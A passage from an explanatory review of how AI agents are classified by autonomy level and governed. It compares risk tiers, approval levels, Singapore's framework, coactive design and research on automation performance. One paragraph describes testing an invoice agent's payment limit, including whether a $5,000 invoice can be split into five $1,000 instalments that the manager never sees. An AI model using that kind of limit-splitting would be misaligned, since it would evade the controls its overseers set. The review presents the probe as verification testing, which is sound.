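The largest disagreement is over action authority. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents by their ability to execute financial or commercial actions, and their rubric gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority", yet they score their example 1. An assessor could argue that the invoice agent's $1,000 limit makes its authority less than full. Persistence has a similar problem. They justify a 2 by citing account history that the agent keeps across sessions, but the rubric gives 2 for memory within a session and 3 for long-term memory.

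These choices affect which controls apply. Tier 2 controls include limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. Tier 3 adds measures such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the company may need its board's approval before deployment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different users may reach different results.

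If the company required the manager to approve every payment, the autonomy score would fall to 1 and the user role to L1, but the agent would stay in Tier 3 because it could still pay suppliers through the bank. To reach Tier 2, the company would have to limit the agent to preparing payments, have a clerk send them, and delete the agent's memory after each session. ARC therefore gives companies more reason to remove permissions than to add approvals. This is sensible if managers tend to approve requests without reading them, but it also means that a manager's careful checking does not lower the tier.

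### Most agents end up in the top tier

Liu and colleagues apply ARC to seven typical agents and put four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a developer types is in Tier 2, because it remembers the current session and may see confidential code. However, a separate table in their paper lists Tier 1 as the expected result for such a tool.

The tiers also don't match the autonomy levels. A decision support system that only advises people is at L1 to L2, but it is in Tier 3 because it may use regulated data such as medical records. The typical transaction agent is at L3 but in Tier 2. This is good evidence that an autonomy level is a poor substitute for a risk assessment, at least in the judgement of people who included levels in their own assessment.

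Liu and colleagues accept that their approach may look too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service (NHS) introduced despite its high-risk features and which, they say, has greatly improved clinical efficiency. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings let developers build safeguards. The approach is reasonable for deciding which agents deserve a closer look but less useful for setting priorities, because a company with 50 agents in Tier 3 still has to decide which to examine first.

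### A level as a trigger for controls

In Reavis's proposal, by contrast, an agent's level determines who must authorise it. Reavis modelled the six levels on the driving standard J3016 and offered the proposal for discussion, not as a finished standard.

| Level | What people do | Who might authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Take every action themselves | Not specified |
| 1, assisted | Approve each action | Business owner |
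| 2, supervised | Approve a plan or a batch of actions | Manager and security team |
| 3, conditional | Set boundaries and handle cases outside them | Formal review board |
| 4, high autonomy | Watch for problems and intervene | Executives, who formally accept the risk |
| 5, full autonomy | Give only strategic oversight | Nobody at present |

The invoice agent is at level 3 on Reavis's scale, although it was at L4 on the user-role scale. One of Reavis's examples of a level 3 boundary is an AI system that may approve expenses of up to $1,000. A policy requiring executive approval for all level 4 agents would therefore cover this agent if the policy's author meant the user-role scale, but not if they meant Reavis's.

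This kind of trigger is useful because the company can apply it before deployment without predicting everything that might go wrong, and because anyone who wants more autonomy has to persuade more senior people. The company could also review agents more often at higher levels. Reavis suggests that reviews might be yearly at level 1 and weekly at level 4. An agent could also drop from level 3 to level 1 automatically when monitoring software detects something unusual.

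A shared set of levels also helps companies describe their agents to boards, insurers and regulators, because "AI agent" can mean either a chatbot that drafts replies or a system that changes live software on its own. Reavis estimates that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy, though he bases this on conversations and industry surveys.

But the trigger can require a more senior signature for a higher level that puts less money at risk from a careless approval. Suppose the company receives 400 invoices a month, averaging $2,000 each. At level 2, a manager approves the whole batch with one click, and the agent pays out $800,000. At level 3, the $1,000 limit per invoice means the agent can pay at most $400,000 without asking.

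Reavis anticipates this problem and suggests a matrix that sets controls for each combination of autonomy and capability. For financial transactions, the matrix might require approval of every payment at level 1, a limit on each batch at level 2, and limits on amounts and vendors at level 3. He also asks whether any AI system should have level 4 autonomy over actions that could cause irreversible harm. With a matrix, a company could ban that combination and still allow level 4 for routine work such as adjusting computing capacity.

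### Which level does a product have?

A rule that depends on levels needs somebody to assign them. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is the largest set of ratings based on the five user roles, and it also uses a level as a simple rule of its own, since an agent had to reach at least L2 to be included. The ratings differ by type of product:

| Type of product | Typical levels | Examples |
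|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1 to L3, higher in some modes | Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT |
| Browser agents | L4 to L5 | Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use |
| Business agents, while a customer designs them | L1 to L2 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n |
| The same business agents, once deployed | Often L3 to L5 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n |

A single product can span nearly the whole scale. Anthropic's Claude Code is rated L1 to L4 because it resembles a simple chatbot in its planning mode but can take many steps without approval in its auto-approve mode. A law that applied to "agents at L4 or above" would have to specify whether an agent's level depends on its highest available setting or its default. Using the highest setting would cover users who never turn on auto-approve, while using the default would let customers switch an agent with a lower default to L4 without the law applying.

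Seven of the researchers compiled the index from public material, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. They had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 of the index's 1,350 fields, which suggests that they read the documents consistently, but the documents may not describe the products accurately. The researchers invited the developers to correct the entries, but only four developers gave substantive comments. The levels are therefore best treated as descriptions of what each product is supposed to do.

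The index also shows that requiring more safety evidence at higher autonomy levels would be hard. Browser agents were missing information in 60% of the safety fields and business agents in 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Comet, which has the highest autonomy rating in the index, had no published agent-specific safety evaluation.

### Singapore's framework and the EU AI Act

Official guidance uses autonomy more loosely. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announces a guide, launched on 22 January 2026, for organisations that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed the guide, advises organisations to start by assessing the risks of an agent's actions. These risks depend on factors such as the range of actions available, whether people can reverse them, and the agent's level of autonomy.

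The level is therefore one consideration among several. A company following this advice might decide that the main danger from the invoice agent is unrecoverable payments, and restrict the agent to a list of known suppliers without changing the manager's role. IMDA recommends setting such limits, including restrictions on tools and external systems, at the planning stage.

Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The authority revised the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the revision adds case studies and best practices on topics such as third-party agents and automation bias (people's tendency to trust automated output too readily).

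With this flexibility, two companies could assess identical agents and choose different controls, and an outsider would struggle to say whether either had broken the guidance. A numbered trigger would make violations clearer, but it would again rank payments in the wrong order.

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it does not define those levels. The phrase helps determine what counts as AI, but a company cannot use it to assign its agent a level. The Act's risk categories are a separate classification, which Liu and colleagues describe as four tiers with binding obligations for high-risk systems.

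### Keeping an agent at its level

All these rules assume that an agent stays at its assigned level. Reavis argues that a written policy isn't enough to ensure this, and that software has to enforce the boundary. If a policy permits an agent to change only test systems, but the agent also has the password for live systems, nothing prevents it from changing the live ones. At level 1, enforcement might be a gate that holds every action until a person approves it. At level 3, it might be a program that compares each action with the boundaries, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person.

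He does not say how to verify that a system operates at its claimed level. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose are one possible answer. For the invoice agent, a tester could use the agent's own credentials to request a payment of $1,001 and see whether the bank refuses it. The tester should also submit a $5,000 invoice and check whether the agent can pay it in five instalments of $1,000. Each instalment would be within the limit, so the manager would never see a request.

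## Coactive design: the case for analysing interdependence instead of levels

Some engineers object to designing systems around levels of autonomy, however carefully the levels are defined. The Defense Science Board, which gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, officially backed this objection in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force on autonomy reviewed many studies of levels funded by the Department of Defense (DoD), concluded that they did little to help designers, and recommended that the department stop using levels.

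The task force wanted more automation. It found that the armed forces underused functions that already worked, such as automatic landing and returning to base after losing radio contact. It blamed this partly on poor design and partly on a lack of trust among the vehicles' operators.

### Why the Board rejected levels

The Board's most basic complaint is that a vehicle, like MIT's nut-removing program, doesn't have just one level. The Board adds that functions can run at the same time, and that people and computers may divide them differently as a mission goes on. Suppose a drone flies between preset points by itself while an operator aims its camera. If the weather turns bad, the operator may take over the flying too. A single label for the drone would hide both who does what and how that changes.

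The armed services had nevertheless been turning Sheridan's early work into development plans, with levels as milestones. According to the Defense Science Board, they had misread him, because he meant the levels to describe how a person and a machine interact at a given moment. Such milestones reward engineers for adding functions to the machine. For example, a programme could reach its next milestone by having a drone replan its own route, even if the operator couldn't see why the route had changed. The Board argued that these plans led to brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions but fail badly in others, and that the military then needed extra staff to compensate.

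The Board reports that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single drone combat air patrol. It attributes this to demand that exceeded what the system was designed for. Planners had expected drones to fly 20 patrols, but demand grew to 85 around the clock. The example therefore doesn't show that levels caused the problem.

The Board also keeps part of the idea it rejects, since it still describes autonomy as a single dimension, a "continuum" from complete human control to extensive delegation. Its objection applies most strongly to giving a whole vehicle one position on that continuum for a whole mission.

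### The Board's three-part framework

In place of levels, the Board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways:

- **By user.** An operator controls a vehicle and its sensors, a team leader plans for several vehicles, and a mission commander manages resources across the whole operation. Automation could help all of them, but most of it had gone to the individual vehicle.
- **By phase of the mission.** Software might plan a route before take-off, watch for failures during the flight, and process the data afterwards.
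- **By trade-off.** More automation can improve one aspect of performance and damage another.

The Board lists five trade-offs, paraphrased here:

| Trade-off | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | More precise results in situations that designers understand | The system becomes more brittle |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | Better use of computing resources | The system keeps following the wrong plan |
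| Central or distributed decisions | People at the right rank can tailor actions | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Local or global view | A better balance between breadth and detail | Too much data slows decisions |
| Short-term or long-term goals | More trust, because people can match risks to priorities | Collaboration breaks down |

The Board presented this as a starting point for the department to refine. Three years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry by the head of a Pentagon group on autonomy, repeated the recommendation. The briefing shows that the framework was still in circulation, but not that programme managers used it to make decisions.

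The framework could help a manager notice that a drone's route planner might keep following a bad plan, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding what the operator should see when that happens. A group of researchers centred on the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) had been working on that problem.

### The argument against a single scale

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already criticised levels before the Board's report. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), they argued that the usual approaches to human-machine teams all relied on levels to benchmark the machine and divide up tasks. After the report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues made a fuller case, based mainly on three premises, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013).

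**Autonomy has more than one dimension.** Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, which is a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other, and each combination has its own typical problem:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine has more freedom than it can handle | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
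| **Low self-directedness** | The work is a burden on people | Under-reliance: people don't use what the machine can do |

NASA's early Mars rovers are an example of under-reliance. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers managed them in detail.

Outside the IHMC group, Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil make nearly the same distinction when they rate an AI agent's capability and its permitted autonomy separately. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, which compares definitions of robot autonomy, finds that many of them combine a robot's capability with how far it relies on its relationship with a human partner. The premise is therefore well supported, but it only rules out a single scale, so someone who accepts it could use two.

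The table's two scales, capability and permission, do not measure the problem in its top right corner. A highly capable machine with a suitable amount of freedom can still cause trouble if nobody can tell what it is doing or when it will finish. David Woods, who co-wrote the article, calls this "strong silent automation".

**Levels are not truly ordered.** Bradshaw and colleagues write that it isn't always clear whether one action is higher or lower than another on a scale of autonomy. They give little detail, but two hypothetical research agents illustrate the problem. One chooses its own sources but can't send its report without approval. The other uses only the sources its user supplies but sends its report to clients without approval. Neither is clearly more autonomous, because each does something alone that the other does not.

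The problem grows with the number of functions. If each of the four stages of processing is either manual or automatic, there are 16 possible systems. A strict ranking, in which each step up automates something more and makes no automated stage manual again, can include at most five of them, the fully manual system and one more for each stage added. Ranking more than five means comparing systems that each automate a stage the other leaves manual, which requires a judgement about which functions matter more.

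This is a good objection to giving a whole agent one label, but it is much weaker against some older scales. Sheridan and Verplank's levels apply to a single decision, and the step from approval to veto clearly reduces the person's control over it. The levels in the driving standard J3016 are also ordered, because each one gives the system an additional duty or a wider range of conditions. That ordering leaves many other combinations without a separate level, such as a car that watches the road while a person steers.

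The key issue is how the parties support each other. Bradshaw and colleagues ask readers to imagine a coworker who can do every task alone but can't coordinate with anyone else. This coworker would be a nuisance on a fast-moving project with changing goals. They argue that machines likewise need to be able to work with people, and that levels don't cover this ability because they only describe how to divide the work.

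The article accepts some exceptions, such as certain manufacturing jobs. It also describes NASA's Remote Agent, software for distant spacecraft that had to respond to urgent problems without waiting for a signal to travel to Earth and back. But it notes that people still had crucial roles in nearly all the most challenging deployments up to 2013, including military drones, underwater vehicles and disaster robots.

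That evidence is weaker today. The article predicted that machines' reasoning would remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future, but language models are now far more general than the machines it discussed. However, the premise depends only partly on machines' limitations. A very capable research agent still needs its user to say what the report is for, and the user still needs to know how far she can rely on it.

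The remaining myths, which follow partly from these premises, include the ideas that autonomy is a component engineers can add to a machine and that full autonomy is always desirable. The article also argues that a machine never simply substitutes for a person, because it changes the work that remains. This claim is relevant to whether levels can predict performance.

### Hard and soft interdependence

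The group's alternative is coactive design, a method that starts from the interdependence between people and machines instead of a level of autonomy. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines capacity as everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. For example, a robot may know how to fetch a drink from the refrigerator but lack the capacity because its battery is nearly flat. A person or machine that lacks a required capacity is dependent.

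Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage dependencies in a joint activity. Hard interdependence is necessary for the activity. If a robot can lift 50 pounds and the box weighs 70, somebody has to help. Soft interdependence is optional but makes the work faster, better or more robust. Examples include warning a colleague to watch their step and saying you are running late. Johnson and colleagues have observed that good and great teams often differ in how well they manage soft interdependence, but they give no figures.

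Soft interdependence is the part of teamwork that levels of automation are most likely to leave out. When an agent tells its user that a search is taking longer than expected, no task passes between them, so the agent's autonomy level stays the same. But the user can now decide whether to wait, and may avoid promising someone a report by the afternoon.

Meeting one dependency can also create another. A blind person depends on a guide dog to navigate, but the dog then depends on the person to tell it where to go. A designer who gives an agent a new job should therefore ask what the agent will need from the user, and what the user will need to provide it.

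### How to build the analysis table

The main tool of coactive design is the interdependence analysis table. A designer uses it as follows:

1. Break the job into tasks and sub-tasks.
2. List the capacities that each sub-task requires, such as sensing something, knowing something or making a decision.
3. List the possible teams. In one alternative, the robot performs the sub-task and the person supports it. In another, they swap roles.
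4. Give each party a colour for each capacity.
5. Decide which relationships to support, and work out what each party must be able to see, predict and influence.
6. Build the features that meet these requirements, then check whether they have changed anything elsewhere in the table.

The colours mean different things for the performer and the supporter:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
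| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, because the performer can't manage alone |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A yellow performer with a yellow supporter is a soft relationship that the designer may want to support. If the supporter is red, the performer has to work alone, so the designer should concentrate on making the performer reliable.

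The requirements in step 5 are of three kinds. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means each party knows what the other will do well enough to rely on it when planning its own actions. Directability means each can influence the other through a command, suggestion or warning. The aim is to have enough of each for the chosen relationships. More is not always better, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

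Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Terrence Fong's earlier work. The robot could avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through one, which a person could judge better. The person therefore had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to ask before it proceeded (predictability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). Fong used a handheld device that showed the person a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

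### Two research agents at the same level

The same method can be applied to an AI agent. Suppose an analyst at a charity asks an agent built on a language model to compile a report on government subsidies for heat pumps. Here is part of a table with invented ratings, for the alternative in which the agent performs and the analyst supports it:

| Sub-task | Required capacity | Agent | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
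| Search | Scanning 5,000 results in a few minutes | Green | Red: far too slow to help |
| Obtain articles | Access to journals behind a paywall | Orange | Orange: has to supply some articles |
| Choose sources | Knowing which publishers are reliable | Yellow | Yellow: knows the field |
| Extract figures | Reading tables and units correctly | Yellow | Yellow: can compare figures with the originals |
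| Write the report | Organising findings in clear prose | Green | Green: can save time by supplying an old report as a model |

A complete table would also include the alternative in which the analyst performs each sub-task and the agent supports her. For example, she might choose the sources from a list the agent has ranked.

The table shows two places where the analyst could make the agent more reliable. One design has her approve the list of sources before the agent reads them closely. The other has her approve the finished report before the agent sends it to the charity's trustees. In both designs the agent makes the plan, does the work and asks for one scheduled approval. Both are therefore at L4 in Feng and colleagues' five user roles, where the user is an approver. But they need quite different interfaces:

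| Requirement | Analyst approves the sources | Analyst approves the report |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | She sees who published each source, why the agent chose it and what it left out | She sees each figure next to the original passage, with any calculations |
| Predictability | The agent asks before it reads, and adds no sources later without asking again | The agent asks before it sends, and changes nothing after she approves |
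| Directability | She can reject a source and have the agent find a replacement | She can reject a figure and have the agent correct every conclusion that depends on it |

The designs also differ in which mistakes the analyst can catch. Suppose the agent finds 40 sources, two of them unreliable, and copies 120 figures, six of them wrongly. If the analyst approves the sources, she can remove the two unreliable ones but won't see the copying errors. If she approves the report instead, she can find the six errors by comparing the figures with the originals, but a figure copied correctly from an unreliable source will look fine. At one minute per source and half a minute per figure, checking the sources takes 40 minutes and checking the figures takes an hour.

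Step 6 also requires the agent to save each original passage when it first reads the source, so that it can show the passage next to the figure. A designer who adds the approval screen at the end of the project may find that the agent didn't keep the passages. Both designs also need a way for the analyst to supply paywalled articles, because that is a hard dependency and remains even if she approves something else.

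The level is still useful to the analyst because it indicates that she won't have to direct the work step by step, but the designer can't work out from it what to put on the screen.

### More autonomy in a simulated team

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues tested part of their argument in *Autonomy and interdependence in human-agent-robot teams* (2012), using Blocks World for Teams, a simulation inspired by a classic AI planning problem. They varied the software's autonomy without adding support for interdependence, and examined the effects on several aspects of performance. More autonomy did not steadily improve the team's performance. They concluded that the benefits of automating small, simple tasks don't necessarily carry over to more complex joint work.

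One counterexample is enough to refute the belief that more autonomy always helps, which the paper describes as common. A single case can't show how often more autonomy hurts, or at what point. The researchers acknowledge that the task was simple and simulated, but they expected the results to generalise eventually, based on research into human teamwork and their own field exercises.

The experiment also doesn't test coactive design. A test would need to compare agents with and without support for interdependence at every level of autonomy. If the support helped equally at every level, designers would have reason to consider both autonomy and interdependence. The case for starting with interdependence would be much stronger if more autonomy helped only when the support was present.

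### A robot, a fire hose and a competition

The group's most impressive practical result came in 2013 from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas through three tasks: walking over difficult ground, driving a car, and attaching a hose to a spigot and turning a valve. Each task had five versions, with 30 minutes for each attempt, and DARPA delayed all communication by at least half a second.

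Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. IHMC, which had used coactive design throughout, won with 52 points out of 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34.

DARPA limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous robots, but IHMC accepted the resulting penalty so that its operator could do more. The analysis table influenced how the team spent its nine months of preparation. Recognising the hose was easy for the operator and hard for the robot, so the team didn't write software to do it. Instead, the operator placed a virtual hose over the real one on the screen, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to walk. But the operator could contribute almost nothing to balancing because of a half-second delay, so the team put a lot of work into a reliable walking program.

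The best evidence for the method itself comes from the team's attempts to automate picking up the hose. The first script replayed a successful sequence of movements. It often failed because the robot couldn't verify its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then had the script run one step at a time and show each movement in advance. This made it more observable and predictable, but a failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step, which made the script directable.

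During the five hose runs, the operator used 50 of these scripts, half of which ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times in each run to check progress and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts failed, but the team recovered each time by trying again or using another approach.

Recovery mattered because without it the team could have expected to finish about one run in six. This rough estimate assumes that each run needs ten scripts, that 16% of scripts fail, and that failures are independent. The chance of a run with no failures is then 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 17%. Without the operator, the failure rate would presumably have been higher than 16%, since half the scripts needed some intervention.

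Rarely used controls also mattered. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving an on-screen virtual arm, which turned red when the real arm couldn't reach a position. For the other 1%, the operator had to control individual joints. According to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five hose runs without that option. A designer who looked only at average use might well have removed it.

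The competition result is still weak evidence that coactive design works better than other methods. Only one of the leading teams is known to have used it, and nobody assigned methods to teams at random. IHMC may have won because it had better engineers, a better operator or a better walking program. The walking program is especially plausible, because walking was one of the three tasks and the robot also had to walk to the hose. The people who reported the result had also developed the method and competed on the team. They concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. A fairer test would give several comparable teams the same robot and have only some of them use the table.

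### The costs of the analysis

The table is laborious to complete. With two parties, either can be the performer, and both need a rating in each case, so every capacity needs four ratings. With three parties it needs nine. A job with 60 required capacities would take 240 ratings for a person and one agent, and 540 with a second agent. Johnson and colleagues reply that the method saved time overall, because it kept their team from working on problems that the operator could solve easily. That is plausible for a robot that took months to build, but less obviously true for someone who wants to set up a research agent in an afternoon. They could, however, limit the table to the few sub-tasks where a mistake would be serious.

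The ratings also require knowledge that a designer may not have. Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics of levels, cite a 1985 complaint that function allocation methods assumed plentiful data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. The same complaint applies to the colours in the interdependence table. A language model's rating of green or yellow for reading tables depends on the model, the tables and the instructions, and may change when the model is updated. Johnson and colleagues do say that the interdependence table has to change as the design does.

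The method also does not choose the design. The table lists options, but the designer still has to invent features to support them, which Johnson and colleagues say will probably remain "more of an art than a science". This is awkward for a group that criticises levels for giving designers too little guidance. But the method does give designers something definite to check, such as whether Fong's obstacle display shows the obstacle clearly enough for a person to judge it.

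A more serious limitation for governance is that the table produces no single label. A board of directors can require extra approval for every agent above a certain level, as Reavis proposes, but it can't easily base a rule on a page of coloured cells. Buyers would also struggle to compare two products by their tables, especially if different people had filled them in.

These limitations suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. A company might use levels to decide which agents need a careful review, then use an interdependence table in the review. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome Kaber's proposal to extend models of automation to include teamwork and trust, which would bring the two approaches closer together. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, has defended levels as useful to designers. Sheridan agrees that his levels were never meant to prescribe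 a design, so the disagreement is narrower than the phrase "deadly myths" implies. It is mostly about whether levels are still useful for other purposes.

### Measuring interdependence in teams of AI agents

*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) proposes a formal measure of interdependence for teams of people and AI agents that doesn't use the coloured table. It counts an interdependence when one party's action creates a condition that the other party's later action requires. In a simulated kitchen task, this happens when one player puts down an onion that the other then picks up. The interdependence is constructive if it contributes to the goal and the players aren't just passing the same onion back and forth.

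The advantage of this measure over the table is that a program can calculate it from a record of what the team did. It could show that a person and an agent completed a job without really cooperating. But it covers only part of coactive design. A warning that a source looks unreliable might greatly improve a report, yet the measure would miss the warning if the next action was possible without it.

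*COOP$^2$* (2026) traces cooperation among agents built on language models, with no people involved. The agents gather resources in a simulated world, where they need wood before stone and stone before coal. Agents that worked individually could take more steps in the available time, but smaller models often spent those steps collecting more wood. When the agents discussed their plans in a fixed order, they chose tasks that were better aligned, but they spent more time waiting and tended to follow whoever spoke first instead of moving on to more valuable resources.

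Coordination therefore has drawbacks that a designer must weigh against its benefits. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that coactive design doesn't directly address how to control these drawbacks, although the table can show where support is most likely to help. In the heat pump example, the table would show that both approvals are worthwhile, but not that the agent might sit idle all weekend because the analyst left on Friday before approving its sources.

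## Whether levels predict how well people perform

A designer who raises a system's level of automation usually expects a benefit, such as faster work or a less tired operator. Coactive design starts from interdependence instead of this expectation. But if levels reliably predicted how well people perform, designers would have a good reason to keep using them despite their other faults. Researchers in cognitive engineering, the study of how people think and work with complex machines, have argued for more than two decades about whether they do.

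### Automation changes the work that remains

Lists of what people and machines each do better go back to a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), they later became known as MABA-MABA lists, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who follows one gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better.

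Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object that this method relies on substitution, the assumption that a machine can take over one piece of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They think the more pressing question is how to make people and machines "get along together".

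At level 2 in the driving standard J3016, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. A list of the driver's tasks would have two fewer items, but drivers now have to keep watching a system that rarely needs help, resist boredom, and keep up driving skills they no longer use on the trip. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* includes all of these among the new skills that drivers need in order to recover when the automation fails. They were hardly separate tasks before, because steering kept drivers attentive and in practice.

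It is therefore hard to tell from the list whether the driver's workload will fall. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) similarly argued that automating industrial plants may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them, and discussed the usual arrangement in which the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions.

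Dekker and Woods's substitution argument is a convincing criticism of task lists, but it doesn't rule out predictions based on levels, because the new work that automation creates can be predictable. If every level 2 car bored drivers in roughly the same way, the level would be a useful warning. The argument is a reason to doubt such predictions until somebody has tested them.

### What a level leaves out

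Christopher Miller objects to the levels themselves. In an abstract included in ScienceGate's publication list *continuous analog*, he argues that relationships between people and automation vary continuously and in many ways at once. A scale divides this variation into blocks and treats everything within a block as the same.

Miller's counterexample is an ordinary email filter. Here is a version with invented numbers, for a filter that handles 1,000 messages a week:

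| What the filter does | Messages | Nearest level on the 2000 list |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the message without telling the user | 600 | 9 or 10 |
| Moves it to a junk folder that the user can open | 150 | 8 |
| Delivers it with a warning | 50 | 4 |
| Delivers it normally | 200 | No obvious level |

Labelling the whole filter "level 9" would describe how it handles most of the messages, but it would hide the difference that matters most to a user waiting for a job offer. She can recover the offer from the junk folder, but not after the filter deletes it. Giving each of the four stages of processing its own level doesn't solve the problem, because the filter analyses all 1,000 messages automatically and treats them differently only within one stage, choosing an action.

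Miller accepts that levels can be very useful if they remove confusing detail and keep the relationships that explain what happens. But he thinks researchers don't yet know enough about people and automation to tell which details they can safely drop, so they should develop better models first and derive the levels from them.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe a practical example of this difficulty. For a 1998 experiment in a nuclear control-room simulator, two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classified them by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications from records of the plant's automatic devices, such as controllers and protection systems. Their formulas used the number of active devices, how long each ran, and how much the operators did by hand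 instead. No formula matched the experts' classifications, and by choosing among the formulas they could justify almost any classification.

The paper suggests that levels may have no basis in reality. However, its result concerns a single level for a whole scenario with many devices, so it is much weaker evidence against scales for single decisions, such as Sheridan and Verplank's.

A rough scale could also be useful before anyone fully understands why it works. A doctor can use a patient's age to estimate the risk of an operation, even though age leaves out nearly everything else about the patient. In practice, levels are useful if they predict anything a designer cares about.

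### The predicted trade-off

The best-known prediction is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. While automation works, having more of it should improve people's performance and lower their workload. When it fails, people who had more automation should perform worse than those who had less, because they have lost situation awareness.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the lumberjack model with software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. The model predicts that surgeons using a more automated version will be faster and more accurate while the software works, but that their performance will suffer more if it makes an error.

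The same reasoning applies in a control room. Suppose software in one plant diagnoses faults and leaves the operator to choose the remedy, while software in another also chooses and applies the remedy. The second operator has more time for other equipment. But she hasn't had to think about what the plant needs, so if the software stops in the middle of a fault, she first has to find out what it has already done.

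To test the prediction, researchers need to know which of two systems is more automated. They use the degree of automation (the "DOA" in the article's title), which rises when a system has a higher level of automation at the same stage of processing or automates a later stage. They can't use it to rank two systems if each is more automated than the other at a different stage.

If the prediction holds, a designer can use it to decide how far to automate. A company that can't tolerate slow recovery from failures should automate less and accept slower routine work, while one whose failures are harmless should automate more.

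### What 18 experiments found

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and then by result, treating two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if there is no relationship.

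| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation in individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, worse in 1, no relationship in 3 |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, higher in 2, no relationship in 4 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse in 5, better in 2, no relationship in 4 |

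All four averages are in the predicted direction. The evidence is strong for routine performance, moderate for performance after a breakdown, and fairly weak for workload and situation awareness. The averages for workload and situation awareness were only borderline significant, even though the team used one-sided tests, which more easily detect an effect in the expected direction.

These figures measure how consistent the effect is, not how large. If each increase in automation makes people significantly faster, tau is 1 whether they save a second or an hour. A designer usually needs the size as well. Suppose more automation saves two minutes on each routine job but adds 30 minutes to each job where it fails. It saves time overall if it fails on fewer than one job in 16. If a failure adds 300 minutes instead, the threshold is one job in 151. The meta-analysis supports the direction of both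 effects, but a designer can't use it to choose between these thresholds.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for where the losses begin. Six of the experiments compared automation that only helped people gather and analyse information with automation that also helped them choose an action. In these, average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers therefore advise designers who are worried about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They suggest that people understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember a word better when they have had to produce it.

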